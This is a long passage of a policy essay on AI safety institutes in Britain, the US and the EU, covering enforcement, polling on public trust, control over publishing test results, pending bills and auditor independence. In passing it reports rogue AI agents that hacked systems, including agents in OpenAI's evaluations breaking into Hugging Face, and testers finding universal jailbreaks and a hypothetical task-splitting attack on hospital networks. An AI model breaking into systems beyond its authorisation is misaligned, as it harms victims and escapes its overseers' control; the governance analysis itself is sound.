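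Critics fear that political leaders will trade enforcement for something else they want. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a law on how the largest platforms treat competitors. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Any large fine under the AI Act would probably fall on an American company too, and the commissioners who approved it would have to consider possible US tariffs on European exports.

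Some evidence suggests that such concerns affect AI policy. After more than 20 interviews, New York Times reporters found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm, and that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

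The clearest example is the delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The Commission proposed postponing them, and the Parliament and member states agreed. Most will now apply from December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An independent regulator could not have stopped legislators from delaying the rules, but its leaders would not have been proposing to delay parts of a law they were preparing to enforce.

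Virkkunen's job also combines enforcement with industrial policy. In October 2025 she presented a "Buy European AI" preference for public contracts, according to Open Future's *The European Commission presents the "Apply AI" Strategy* (2025). In June 2026, after an American order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, she described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The remark was sensible for an official promoting industry, but odd for one who would soon be investigating Anthropic.

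There is no public evidence that the AI Office has gone easier on European developers such as Mistral, and its first requests included European companies. But an American company that is fined will surely mention Virkkunen's other responsibilities, and a regulator with no role in industrial policy would be harder to accuse of favoritism.

Political pressure can also favour stricter enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, he could direct that complaint at people who must answer to Parliament.

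### Does political weight make companies comply?

The argument for leaving enforcement with the Commission is that ignoring it is too risky for companies. The Commission regulates them under several laws at once, proposes new laws and negotiates with their governments. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their hacking incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine them under the AI Act, but the Act already required them to report serious incidents. They may therefore have told the Commission because the law required it, rather than because of its political influence.

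OpenAI had also volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* notes that the Commission had said a month earlier that ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which would bring extra duties. The company had a reason to improve relations with Brussels, though it was also promoting its security products to European governments.

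Google is a better example. In September, two months after the fine, it changed how it displayed search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment. The Commission had imposed the fine despite the risk of American retaliation, and it got at least part of what it wanted. This is good evidence that a political body can confront a powerful company, but it doesn't show how many cases the Commission decided not to open.

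The Commission's political weight achieved much less with Anthropic. By May, the Commission had met the company four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access, while UK AISI had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. UK AISI had neither legal powers nor a market of 450 million people, but its testers' work was useful to the company.

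Agence Europe reports that 40 of the EU AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, less than half the number of technical staff at UK AISI. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 extra posts in July, but the New York Times still counted about 40 people in the safety unit in September. A legal right to inspect a model is of little use without people who know what to look for, as Japan's nuclear regulator showed before 2011.

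The companies that received the copyright requests are another counterexample. A year after their duties began, more than 30 of them had neither published a training summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks, even though the Commission had the same political weight with them as with OpenAI. They started to answer only after receiving formal requests backed by fines.

It is easy to confuse political weight with legal powers and the size of the EU market, both of which an independent agency could have. Ireland's data protection authority, which is completely independent in law, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. It had not wanted to impose a fine, but the other European authorities overruled it. A company would have little reason to take such a fine less seriously just because an independent agency imposed it.

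The Commission's political influence would matter more if the US government blocked European testers from accessing American models. An independent agency would then need the Commission to negotiate for it, much as UK AISI needed British ministers to.

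## Does public trust depend on independence, and does it help a body to be heeded?

People in Britain and the United States say they want independent oversight of AI, but there is little evidence that they trust a body more because the law protects it from politicians. In Britain, most people have no opinion of the institute that tests AI for their government. Public trust has therefore given AI safety bodies little protection so far.

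### How a published finding creates pressure

An institute without legal powers can still give a company reason to act on a finding by publishing it. Suppose testers discover that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, and the company releases the chatbot anyway. If the finding stays private, the company risks little until somebody gets hurt, but once it is published, customers may switch to a rival, insurers may charge more, and an MP may ask the minister why the product is on sale.

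Public pressure makes a company or minister heed a finding only if several conditions hold. The finding has to come out while the decision is still open, because a report that appears a year later concerns a model that few people still use. Journalists or specialists have to notice it and explain it. People have to believe it, even if the company disputes it. They also need somebody to blame and a way to act, so a report that names no company doesn't put pressure on anyone in particular. Finally, the company or minister has to expect more harm from the criticism than from the remedy, and a company earning billions from a model may accept a week of bad headlines rather than fix the problem.

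If each of these five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, publication would lead to action only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, but the calculation shows that publication can often fail to lead to action even when each condition usually holds.

The prospect of publication can also change a company's behavior. A company that expects a critical report may fix the fault before the report comes out, and the report is then favorable. This makes the effect of publication hard to measure. It also means that a company's guess about whom the public would believe can matter as much as what the public actually thinks.

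### Whom do people trust to oversee AI?

British polls show strong support for independent regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports an Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 adults in late 2025, in which 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently. In the same poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. NatCen reports a lower figure from another British survey, in which 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely. The wording may explain the gap, since it is easier to agree that independence is important than to pick a regulator over other candidates.

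These polls don't show whom the public wants the regulator to be independent of. In focus groups for *UK Compass*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, participants worried mainly about AI companies. An NHS clinician said the government's position "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating". A civil servant described official advisory groups full of current and former staff of AI labs. Legal protection from ministers would not address this complaint.

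In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose one of the other options, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership, ahead of the US government and private firms. The question was about operating AI systems, not overseeing them, and the options did not include an independent regulator. But the result is consistent with a Brookings review of opinion research, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which found that people trust neither companies nor governments to regulate AI well on their own.

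Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, a week after the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's newest models offline. It found that 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety tests, and the same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. But when asked about a specific case, whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. A tester trying to turn a finding into pressure needs people to take a view on this kind of question.

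People may also care less about who regulates AI than about what the rules are for. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, run in December 2025, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented policies. The policies differed in several ways at once, which makes it possible to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. A policy that put safety before innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The effect of putting government in charge instead of companies was about a quarter as large. People in Britain, the United States, Germany and China preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The experiment did not include an independent body, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one to government or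 companies.

Trust in a government tester may also change with the party in power. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans by February that the US government could regulate AI effectively. A body visibly separate from the government might avoid some of these shifts, though its critics could still decide that it favored the other party.

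### Have people heard of the institutes?

*UK Compass* is the best evidence on how the British public sees UK AISI. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for the study in December 2025. Its net scores are the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. Independent regulators scored +26, the highest of any institution. UK AISI scored −8, and 54% had no opinion of it, the highest share for any institution. AI companies scored −24, or −33 when the question called them American.

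The study concludes that the public wants an independent watchdog with legal powers instead of the institute in its current form. The scores are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. "Independent regulators" is a flattering description of a whole category, while the institute is one unfamiliar organisation. If 54% had no opinion, only about 19% had a favourable view and 27% an unfavourable one. Some of the 27% may have disliked anything with "AI" in its name.

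*UK AI Compass*, a shorter presentation of the study's results, states that 78% want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers. The full study describes the 78% as supporting government power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, which is not quite the same as supporting the institute.

Australians knew even less about their new institute. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), only 9% of 2,010 adults surveyed in January had heard of either the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. After reading a short description of the institute's job, 57% expected it to be effective and 24% ineffective. The campaign wants stronger rules, and the description mentioned only what the institute was supposed to achieve. Opinions formed this quickly probably wouldn't last through a public dispute between the institute and a large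 company.

None of these American surveys reports how many people have heard of CAISI. The figure is probably low, since the centre has published less than UK AISI.

### Does independence make people trust a decision?

*Independent agencies, credible policies?*, by Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, tested whether people who read about the European Medicines Agency's institutional independence from EU institutions and member states would find its assessment of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine more credible and be more willing to get vaccinated. The experiment involved about 5,000 people in the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and France, a few weeks after the EU approved the vaccine. Some participants read about the agency's independence, and others read neutral facts about the agency. An early summary, written before data collection had finished, confirms that the text about independence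 made people see the agency as more independent, but it does not report whether they also found the assessment more credible.

Legal independence is invisible to most people, so an agency's visible behaviour might matter more. Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026) tested this in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* with 1,519 people in Finland and Slovakia. Everyone read that their national parliament wanted the European Food Safety Authority to change its advice on storing aged meat. In one version the agency refused, and in the other it gave in. Some participants also read about the science behind the advice, or that bodies such as the World Health Organization had endorsed it. All participants then rated how much they trusted the agency and accepted its advice.

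Participants noticed when the agency had given in, rating its advice 0.65 points less independent on a seven-point scale. But giving in had no direct effect on how legitimate they considered the agency. About 760 people read each version, so the experiment would probably have detected a difference of around a fifth of a point, and any average effect was likely small.

Endorsement by other respected bodies did make the agency seem more legitimate. So did a message expressing care for consumers and their families, but that result is less certain. All participants answered the same questions before and after seeing the message, so repeating the questions could explain some of the change.

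The experiment is a limited guide to AI. It concerned meat storage, which attracts little controversy, and pressure from a national parliament on a European agency. A scientist who publicly contradicts her own minister about a dangerous product might make a stronger impression.

People may also judge an agency mainly by whether they like its answer. In *Independent agencies, credible policies?*, an article on European food safety regulation, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected credibility to depend partly on whether a decision matched people's existing beliefs. If so, somebody who fears AI might trust an institute's warning but doubt its reassurance, and an investor worried about losses might do the opposite. An agency's defiance of politicians could then please some people and annoy others, leaving average trust unchanged. Mazepus and Rimkutė's average result is consistent with this but doesn't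 show that it happened.

Legal powers may increase trust slightly. The Brechner Center's *Study* summarises research in several European countries on regulators of farming, banking and health data. People trusted these regulators more if the regulators could impose large fines, especially people who had little trust in them to begin with. The effect was weak and varied between countries.

Ministers, officials and company executives are more likely than the public to know what a body's statute says. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* describes an experiment with 752 such decision-makers in six countries. The experiment tested whether trust depended on an agency's performance and on whether the agency was national or European, but it did not test the effect of legal independence. This gap matters because an AI institute has to persuade these people first.

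Legal independence probably affects public trust indirectly, if at all. A director with legal protection can more safely publish awkward results, which outside experts can then check and endorse if they can see the evidence. Their endorsement seems more likely to win public trust than the legal protection itself.

### Who controls publication?

The institutes' founding documents and laws leave most decisions about publication to the government, as the table shows.

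| Question | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The institute day to day, within a government department | The Commerce Department, with the White House intervening in 2026 | The Commission |
| What has the public seen? | Research, trends and tests of some named models | Assessments of some models, including Chinese ones | The subjects of its requests, but not the answers |
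| What stays with the developer or government? | Detailed faults and ways to exploit them | Most results since mid-2026 | Companies' documents and replies |
| Can a developer delay publication? | Depends on its agreement with the institute | Depends on its agreement with the centre | It can object that publication would reveal trade secrets |
| Can political leaders delay it? | No law prevents this | Yes, and officials did | Yes |

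In its founding paper for UK AISI, the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations", but said the institute would share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. The paper did not specify who would decide what was appropriate, set a deadline for publication, or rule out a veto by the developer or a minister.

The institute has become more open about which models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names, so readers couldn't tell whose safeguards had failed. When it published findings in April 2026, it named the model, Claude Mythos Preview.

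Publishing a finding does not guarantee that anyone feels pressure from it. In December 2025 the institute released a report on trends in advanced AI, described in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, though the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute took care not to present the report as policy recommendations. A report that finds faults in every company's products and recommends no action is easy for a minister to welcome, and Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed this one as evidence of "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI".

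American law protects companies' secrets more than it protects CAISI's right to publish. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but no law requires CAISI to publish its tests.

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, and contains no general duty to publish evaluations of models. The Commission must publish a list of the models covered by the Act's stricter safety rules, but models are listed for their capabilities, so being on the list doesn't mean a model failed a test. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. This is fair to the company, but the public may not learn about a fault until months after the AI Office found it.

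### The case for confidentiality

The security argument for secrecy, as with CAISI's tests, is that a detailed report could help an attacker. Publishing the exact test questions also lets developers train a model to pass them without making it safer. And if testers are wrong, a company could lose customers over a fault that doesn't exist.

Computer security researchers have a well-established answer to these problems. They tell the maker about a flaw privately, allow a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, and then publish whether or not the maker has acted. Without a deadline, the maker could keep asking for more time. AI faults can be harder to repair than ordinary software flaws, so some details may have to stay secret for longer, even if the result itself is published on time.

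Keeping access to models is a harder problem, because a company that expects embarrassing publicity may stop sharing them. An institute that publishes one damning report and then loses access may do less good than one that privately gets many faults fixed.

Companies also benefit from a tester's reputation. When OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI's work, they presumably hope to reassure customers and governments, who would have little reason to feel reassured if the institute were known never to publish bad news. UK AISI has published ways around companies' safeguards and still received models from them. This suggests that candour and access conflict less than they seem to, although outsiders cannot see what the institute left out to keep its access.

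If testers keep a fault confidential and report it only to the developer, they depend on the developer to fix it. They have the least influence over a company that has decided the repair is too expensive, which is where they need influence most.

### Has public standing protected any AI safety body?

Attention in Parliament and the press made the 2026 dispute over UK AISI's access harder for ministers to ignore, but ministers already had their own reasons to want access restored. The institute's influence still depends mainly on ministers and specialists, as the prime minister's use of its November letter also showed.

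CAISI's experience is more discouraging. It was ordered to stop publishing in the same month that 89% of Americans told Verasight that companies should have to disclose their safety tests, and it was still not publishing in November. People who supported disclosure in general may not have known that a government tester had stopped publishing. Public concern about safety was also high that autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a poll in which 79% of Americans put AI safety ahead of having the most advanced models.

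The EU AI Office has not faced a comparable public test. Its powers come from legislation, so it relies less on popularity to get information, but commissioners may still care whether voters would notice if they dropped a case.

The surveys described here all predate the November letter, so they can't show whether a prime minister quoting UK AISI made people more aware of it or more willing to believe it. Repeating the *UK Compass* question would show whether awareness had grown. To test belief, researchers could show people the same AI test result, attributed at random to the developer, a government department or a legally protected body. They could then add the company's denial and see whose finding people still believed.

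## What would a law have to contain for findings to be acted on?

A law would need to let testers obtain the model, make them publish results by a deadline, and make ministers and the company respond to those results before the release. A power to delay the release would do more than any of these, provided ministers couldn't easily dismiss the person who used it. No bill before Congress in December 2026 contained all four provisions, and the British government still relied on voluntary testing.

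### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have overridden many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats opposed. Its sponsors then tried to pass it in pieces, Transformer reports.

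The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a basis in statute. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors and would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the stricter American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

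None of these was law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Vedomosti reported that Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's legislation through the House by then. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

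| Provision | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A director chosen by the commerce secretary | An under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary | The NSA, with rules from the Commerce Department |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Auditors see unredacted records at any time | Compulsory before release |
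| Publication | Optional, with limits on developers' information | Developers publish redacted audit reports | None reported |
| Answer to a finding | None required | None required if the secretary decides not to act | Developers must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |
| Delay | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Up to 60 days for the review |

### Terms, removal and money

A fixed term and a rule against dismissal protect the head of a body from ministers. They help at the second and third steps, when testers have to reach an awkward finding and make it known. They don't protect the head from companies, and a minister can still appoint a compliant head.

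The AI Security and Innovation Act contains neither provision. The commerce secretary would appoint a director with suitable experience and could presumably dismiss them at any time. CAISI's score on Gilardi's index, calculated as generously as before, would fall from 0.06 to about 0.04 if the secretary's new yearly report on the centre counts as an obligation to Congress. The fall is an oddity of the index, but a body can clearly have its own statute and gain almost no legal independence.

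American courts limit how much Congress could protect the director. Parliament has more freedom, and Britain already has a strong model in the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses can remove them. A parliamentary commission, not a minister, approves its budget.

A protected budget pays for the staff who do the first two steps and stops ministers from cutting funds to punish a finding. The American bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The bill would also let the centre hire no more than 15 experts under special pay rules.

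The section creating the centre would expire after five years. CAISI would then need Congress to renew the section, perhaps soon after publishing something a powerful company disliked. The Brookings commentary *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) called for permanent authority, adequate funding and nonpartisan experts.

### The right to publish

A duty to publish protects the third step from both ministers and companies much better than permission to publish does. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish evaluations when the director thinks it appropriate. This would at least establish that the choice belongs to the director rather than the White House. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss would find it hard to publish against orders.

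The bill would also forbid the centre to publish information that a developer supplied, unless the developer agreed. It is unclear whether this covers test results obtained with the developer's help. If a company gave testers an unreleased model and a description of its safeguards, and the testers used both to find a way round those safeguards, the company could argue that the finding reveals what it supplied.

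Chinese companies that release their models openly would have no such veto, because testers can download those models without the companies' permission. CAISI could therefore publish the faults of Chinese models while American developers blocked reports about theirs.

CAISI's predecessor did better without any statute. In November 2024 it published results from its pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Brookings, and reported that publicly known methods had defeated the model's safeguards. A law could make such reports routine by requiring a short public summary of the results by the day of release, leaving out the attack method for as long as it remained dangerous. That requirement alone would not oblige anyone to act on the results.

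### Getting the model

Access is the first step, and a law can compel an unwilling company to grant it. This power is of little use when a foreign government forbids the company to comply.

The timing of access matters as much as the power to demand it. The American AI Security Act would require access before a model's first release and again after any substantial modification. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. But a model can do harm before it is released. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluations, and that engineers had noticed some of their unauthorised traffic in May without understanding what it meant. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its reporting and suspension rules also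 cover models that a company uses only internally.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a competent test. The FRONTIER Act would give its powers to a new under secretary instead of CAISI, and a critic argues in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that this would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". CAISI already employs people who know how to test models, so building that expertise again elsewhere seems wasteful.

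### A duty to reply

A duty to reply secures the fourth step. It bars ministers and companies from ignoring a finding but leaves them free to reject it.

A law could require the government to respond to findings by a fixed date, as American law does for accident investigations and British law does for climate policy. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, the government must respond to the yearly progress report from its advisory Climate Change Committee. If ministers set a national emissions limit that differs from the committee's advice, they must publish their reasons. The committee can't make ministers cut emissions, but Parliament can question them about their written response.

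An AI law would need much shorter deadlines than the 90 days that accident investigators usually allow for a response. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. With a 90-day deadline, the company's response about the first model could have arrived after it released the second.

None of the American bills would make the commerce secretary explain a decision to ignore a tester's findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the secretary within 72 hours. A secretary who then suspends the model must give reasons, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but the summary includes no such duty for a secretary who does nothing. If the worry is that warnings will be ignored, the secretary's reasons are needed more for inaction than for suspension.

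The AI Security and Innovation Act would instead require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would make it harder to leave CAISI out of a decision like the one on Fable, although officials might claim that a hurried meeting of senior advisers wasn't a formal process.

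Congress is also considering the ROOT CAUSE Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of accidents and recommend remedies, but the board could not enforce them. The board would sit inside the agency that helps defend federal networks, and might have to blame that agency for an attack. Congress took the crash investigators out of the Transportation Department in 1974 to avoid this kind of conflict.

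### The power to delay a release

Only a power to delay ensures the fifth step happens even if a company disagrees. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act would both create this power, but they differ in what happens when the government is unsure or slow.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model would stay available unless the commerce secretary acted. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The secretary could act only if the danger were present or impending and involved at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal modest sums probably wouldn't meet that threshold.

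The American AI Security Act would delay a model's release for 30 days while the NSA reviewed it, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so an agency with too few testers would approve models by default.

Neither bill would give the power to an independent body. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and the commerce secretary's job is to promote American business. The secretary might be too quick to suspend a model if the president disliked its maker, or too slow if the maker was a political ally. The FRONTIER Act would limit the first danger by making its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Under that rule, the June order against Anthropic might have required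 a written finding and a hearing, unless officials had claimed another ground for it.

Other proposals go further. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

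### British proposals

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. One regulator could obtain a model, test it and stop its release without persuading another body, so far less would depend on ministers. But it would also have to defend its own approvals, and if it later found a serious fault in a model it had approved, publishing the fault would mean admitting its mistake.

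Others want a statute for UK AISI itself. This could leave testing with the institute and give enforcement to another body, much as the United States separates crash investigators from the airline regulator. Findings could then stall between the two bodies, so the law would also need to require the enforcer to respond to the institute's findings.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body. It could probably recruit good engineers and get access to models easily, but its members would have a common interest in not alarming the public. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, works because most brokers have to join it, it can expel them, and a federal agency oversees its rules. An AI version without those features would protect testers from ministers but leave them dependent on the companies.

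### Who hires the auditor?

Governments could license private auditors to do some of a state institute's work instead of building a large testing body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, also offers legal protection in exchange for certification. The list of state statutes that Trahan's office compiled in July 2026 includes Illinois's audit law, SB 315, but not SB 813.

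Competition might produce better tests than a single government office would, and a private auditor doesn't depend on a minister for its job. The risk is that certifiers compete by being lenient. Ball proposes safeguards against this, but a developer that can choose its certifier will still be tempted to pick an easy one.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can end the arrangement? | What if the auditor objects? |
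|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company | No law requires a response |
| Ball's plan | The company, from an authorised list | Probably the company | The company, by opting out | The company may lose its legal protection |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, from a licensed list | Probably the company | Not specified in the summary | Imminent catastrophic risks go to the commerce secretary |

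Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an independent checker should be neither paid by the organisation it checks nor answerable to it. This is a useful test, and all three arrangements seem to fail it. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 fails most clearly, since a company that dislikes its auditor can presumably hire another.

Good evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful,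 and the plants then polluted less.

An AI law could copy this by charging developers a compulsory fee and having a public body assign the auditors. AI models are harder to measure than smokestacks, and far fewer people are qualified to audit models. But repeating a sample of tests is practical, and UK AISI or CAISI could do it. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker check, a yearly report to Congress on whether auditors are independent of the industry.

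Auditors also can't do everything a government tester does. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. This matters most for weapons, where testers may need secret information to recognise a dangerous answer.

### Would such a body escape democratic control?

A law that stops ministers from removing the head of an independent body leaves voters with less control, because voters can't remove that person themselves for a bad decision. This objection to independence is weak when applied to independent testing, because ministers still make the decisions after a finding is published, although the finding may make those decisions harder to defend.

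A power to delay a release faces a serious objection, because an unelected official could cost a company billions or deny the public a useful product. The FRONTIER Act answers this by leaving the decision to a politician, but that exposes the decision to trade and party politics. Another solution would let a protected regulator order a short delay and let a minister overrule it, but only if the minister gave reasons to Parliament or Congress before the release. Elected politicians would still make the final decision and would have to take public responsibility for it.

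### Would it lose the minister's ear?

UK AISI's influence came partly from Jade Leung's job as the prime minister's adviser. A separate body might have to wait weeks for a meeting, and intelligence officers might share less with it. But being inside government doesn't guarantee that officials will listen, as CAISI discovered. A legally separate body can also have access to secrets. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a separate statutory body, needs classified information to oversee security at civil nuclear sites.

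A statute can provide for clearances, secondments from the security services and a right to brief the cabinet committee on AI, but it can't recreate the trust between people who work together every day. Some loss of influence is therefore likely, at least at first. That loss would matter most under a prime minister who already wanted to listen.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

A company facing legal demands may answer only what the testers ask, which would hamper testing because testers often don't know which questions to ask. UK AISI obtained Claude Mythos Preview by agreement while the European Commission was still negotiating for it.

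The AI Security and Innovation Act would encourage developers to be candid by barring any American government body from regulating an activity on the basis of information the developer supplied about it. That goes too far, because if a developer's own documents revealed a serious danger, the testers would know about it but a regulator might be unable to act on the evidence.

A reserve power would be a better compromise. Companies that kept to a voluntary agreement would deal only with the testers, and the government could compel the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest contracts as a stage between voluntary publication and law. UK AISI could ask developers to sign contracts setting out how long its testers have with a model and what they may publish. The institute could enforce these contracts without new legislation, but a company could refuse to sign or renew one.

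### Could the law go out of date?

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, a fivefold improvement. At that rate, a developer could match the abilities of a 10²⁶-operation model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. The Act would still cover the largest companies' newest models, but a smaller company could build something equally dangerous without reaching the threshold.

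Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models, partly for this reason. The AI Security and Innovation Act has a simpler remedy: letting CAISI write and update the definition of the systems it tests.

A statute could also assign an institute the wrong job. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports putting CAISI in law but wants it to concentrate on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. If the law confined CAISI to standards, the centre would be permanent but would produce few findings to act on.

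Federal law can also block better state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

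### One flaw, three designs

Suppose testers find on a Monday that a new model will break into hospital networks if a user divides the task into harmless-looking steps. The company plans to release the model the following Monday. It can block the testers' exact method within a day, but a proper repair will take three weeks. In all three designs below, the testers already have the model.

If the institute sits inside a ministry, its director phones the company and the minister's adviser on Monday afternoon. By Tuesday the company's engineers have repeated the attack. If the minister is worried, she calls the chief executive on Wednesday, and the company may well agree to wait three weeks. But suppose the company is about to announce a large data centre in her constituency, and she accepts the one-day fix. On Friday the testers get round the fix. The director can complain to her privately,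 but the model is released the following Monday without the hospitals knowing about the flaw.

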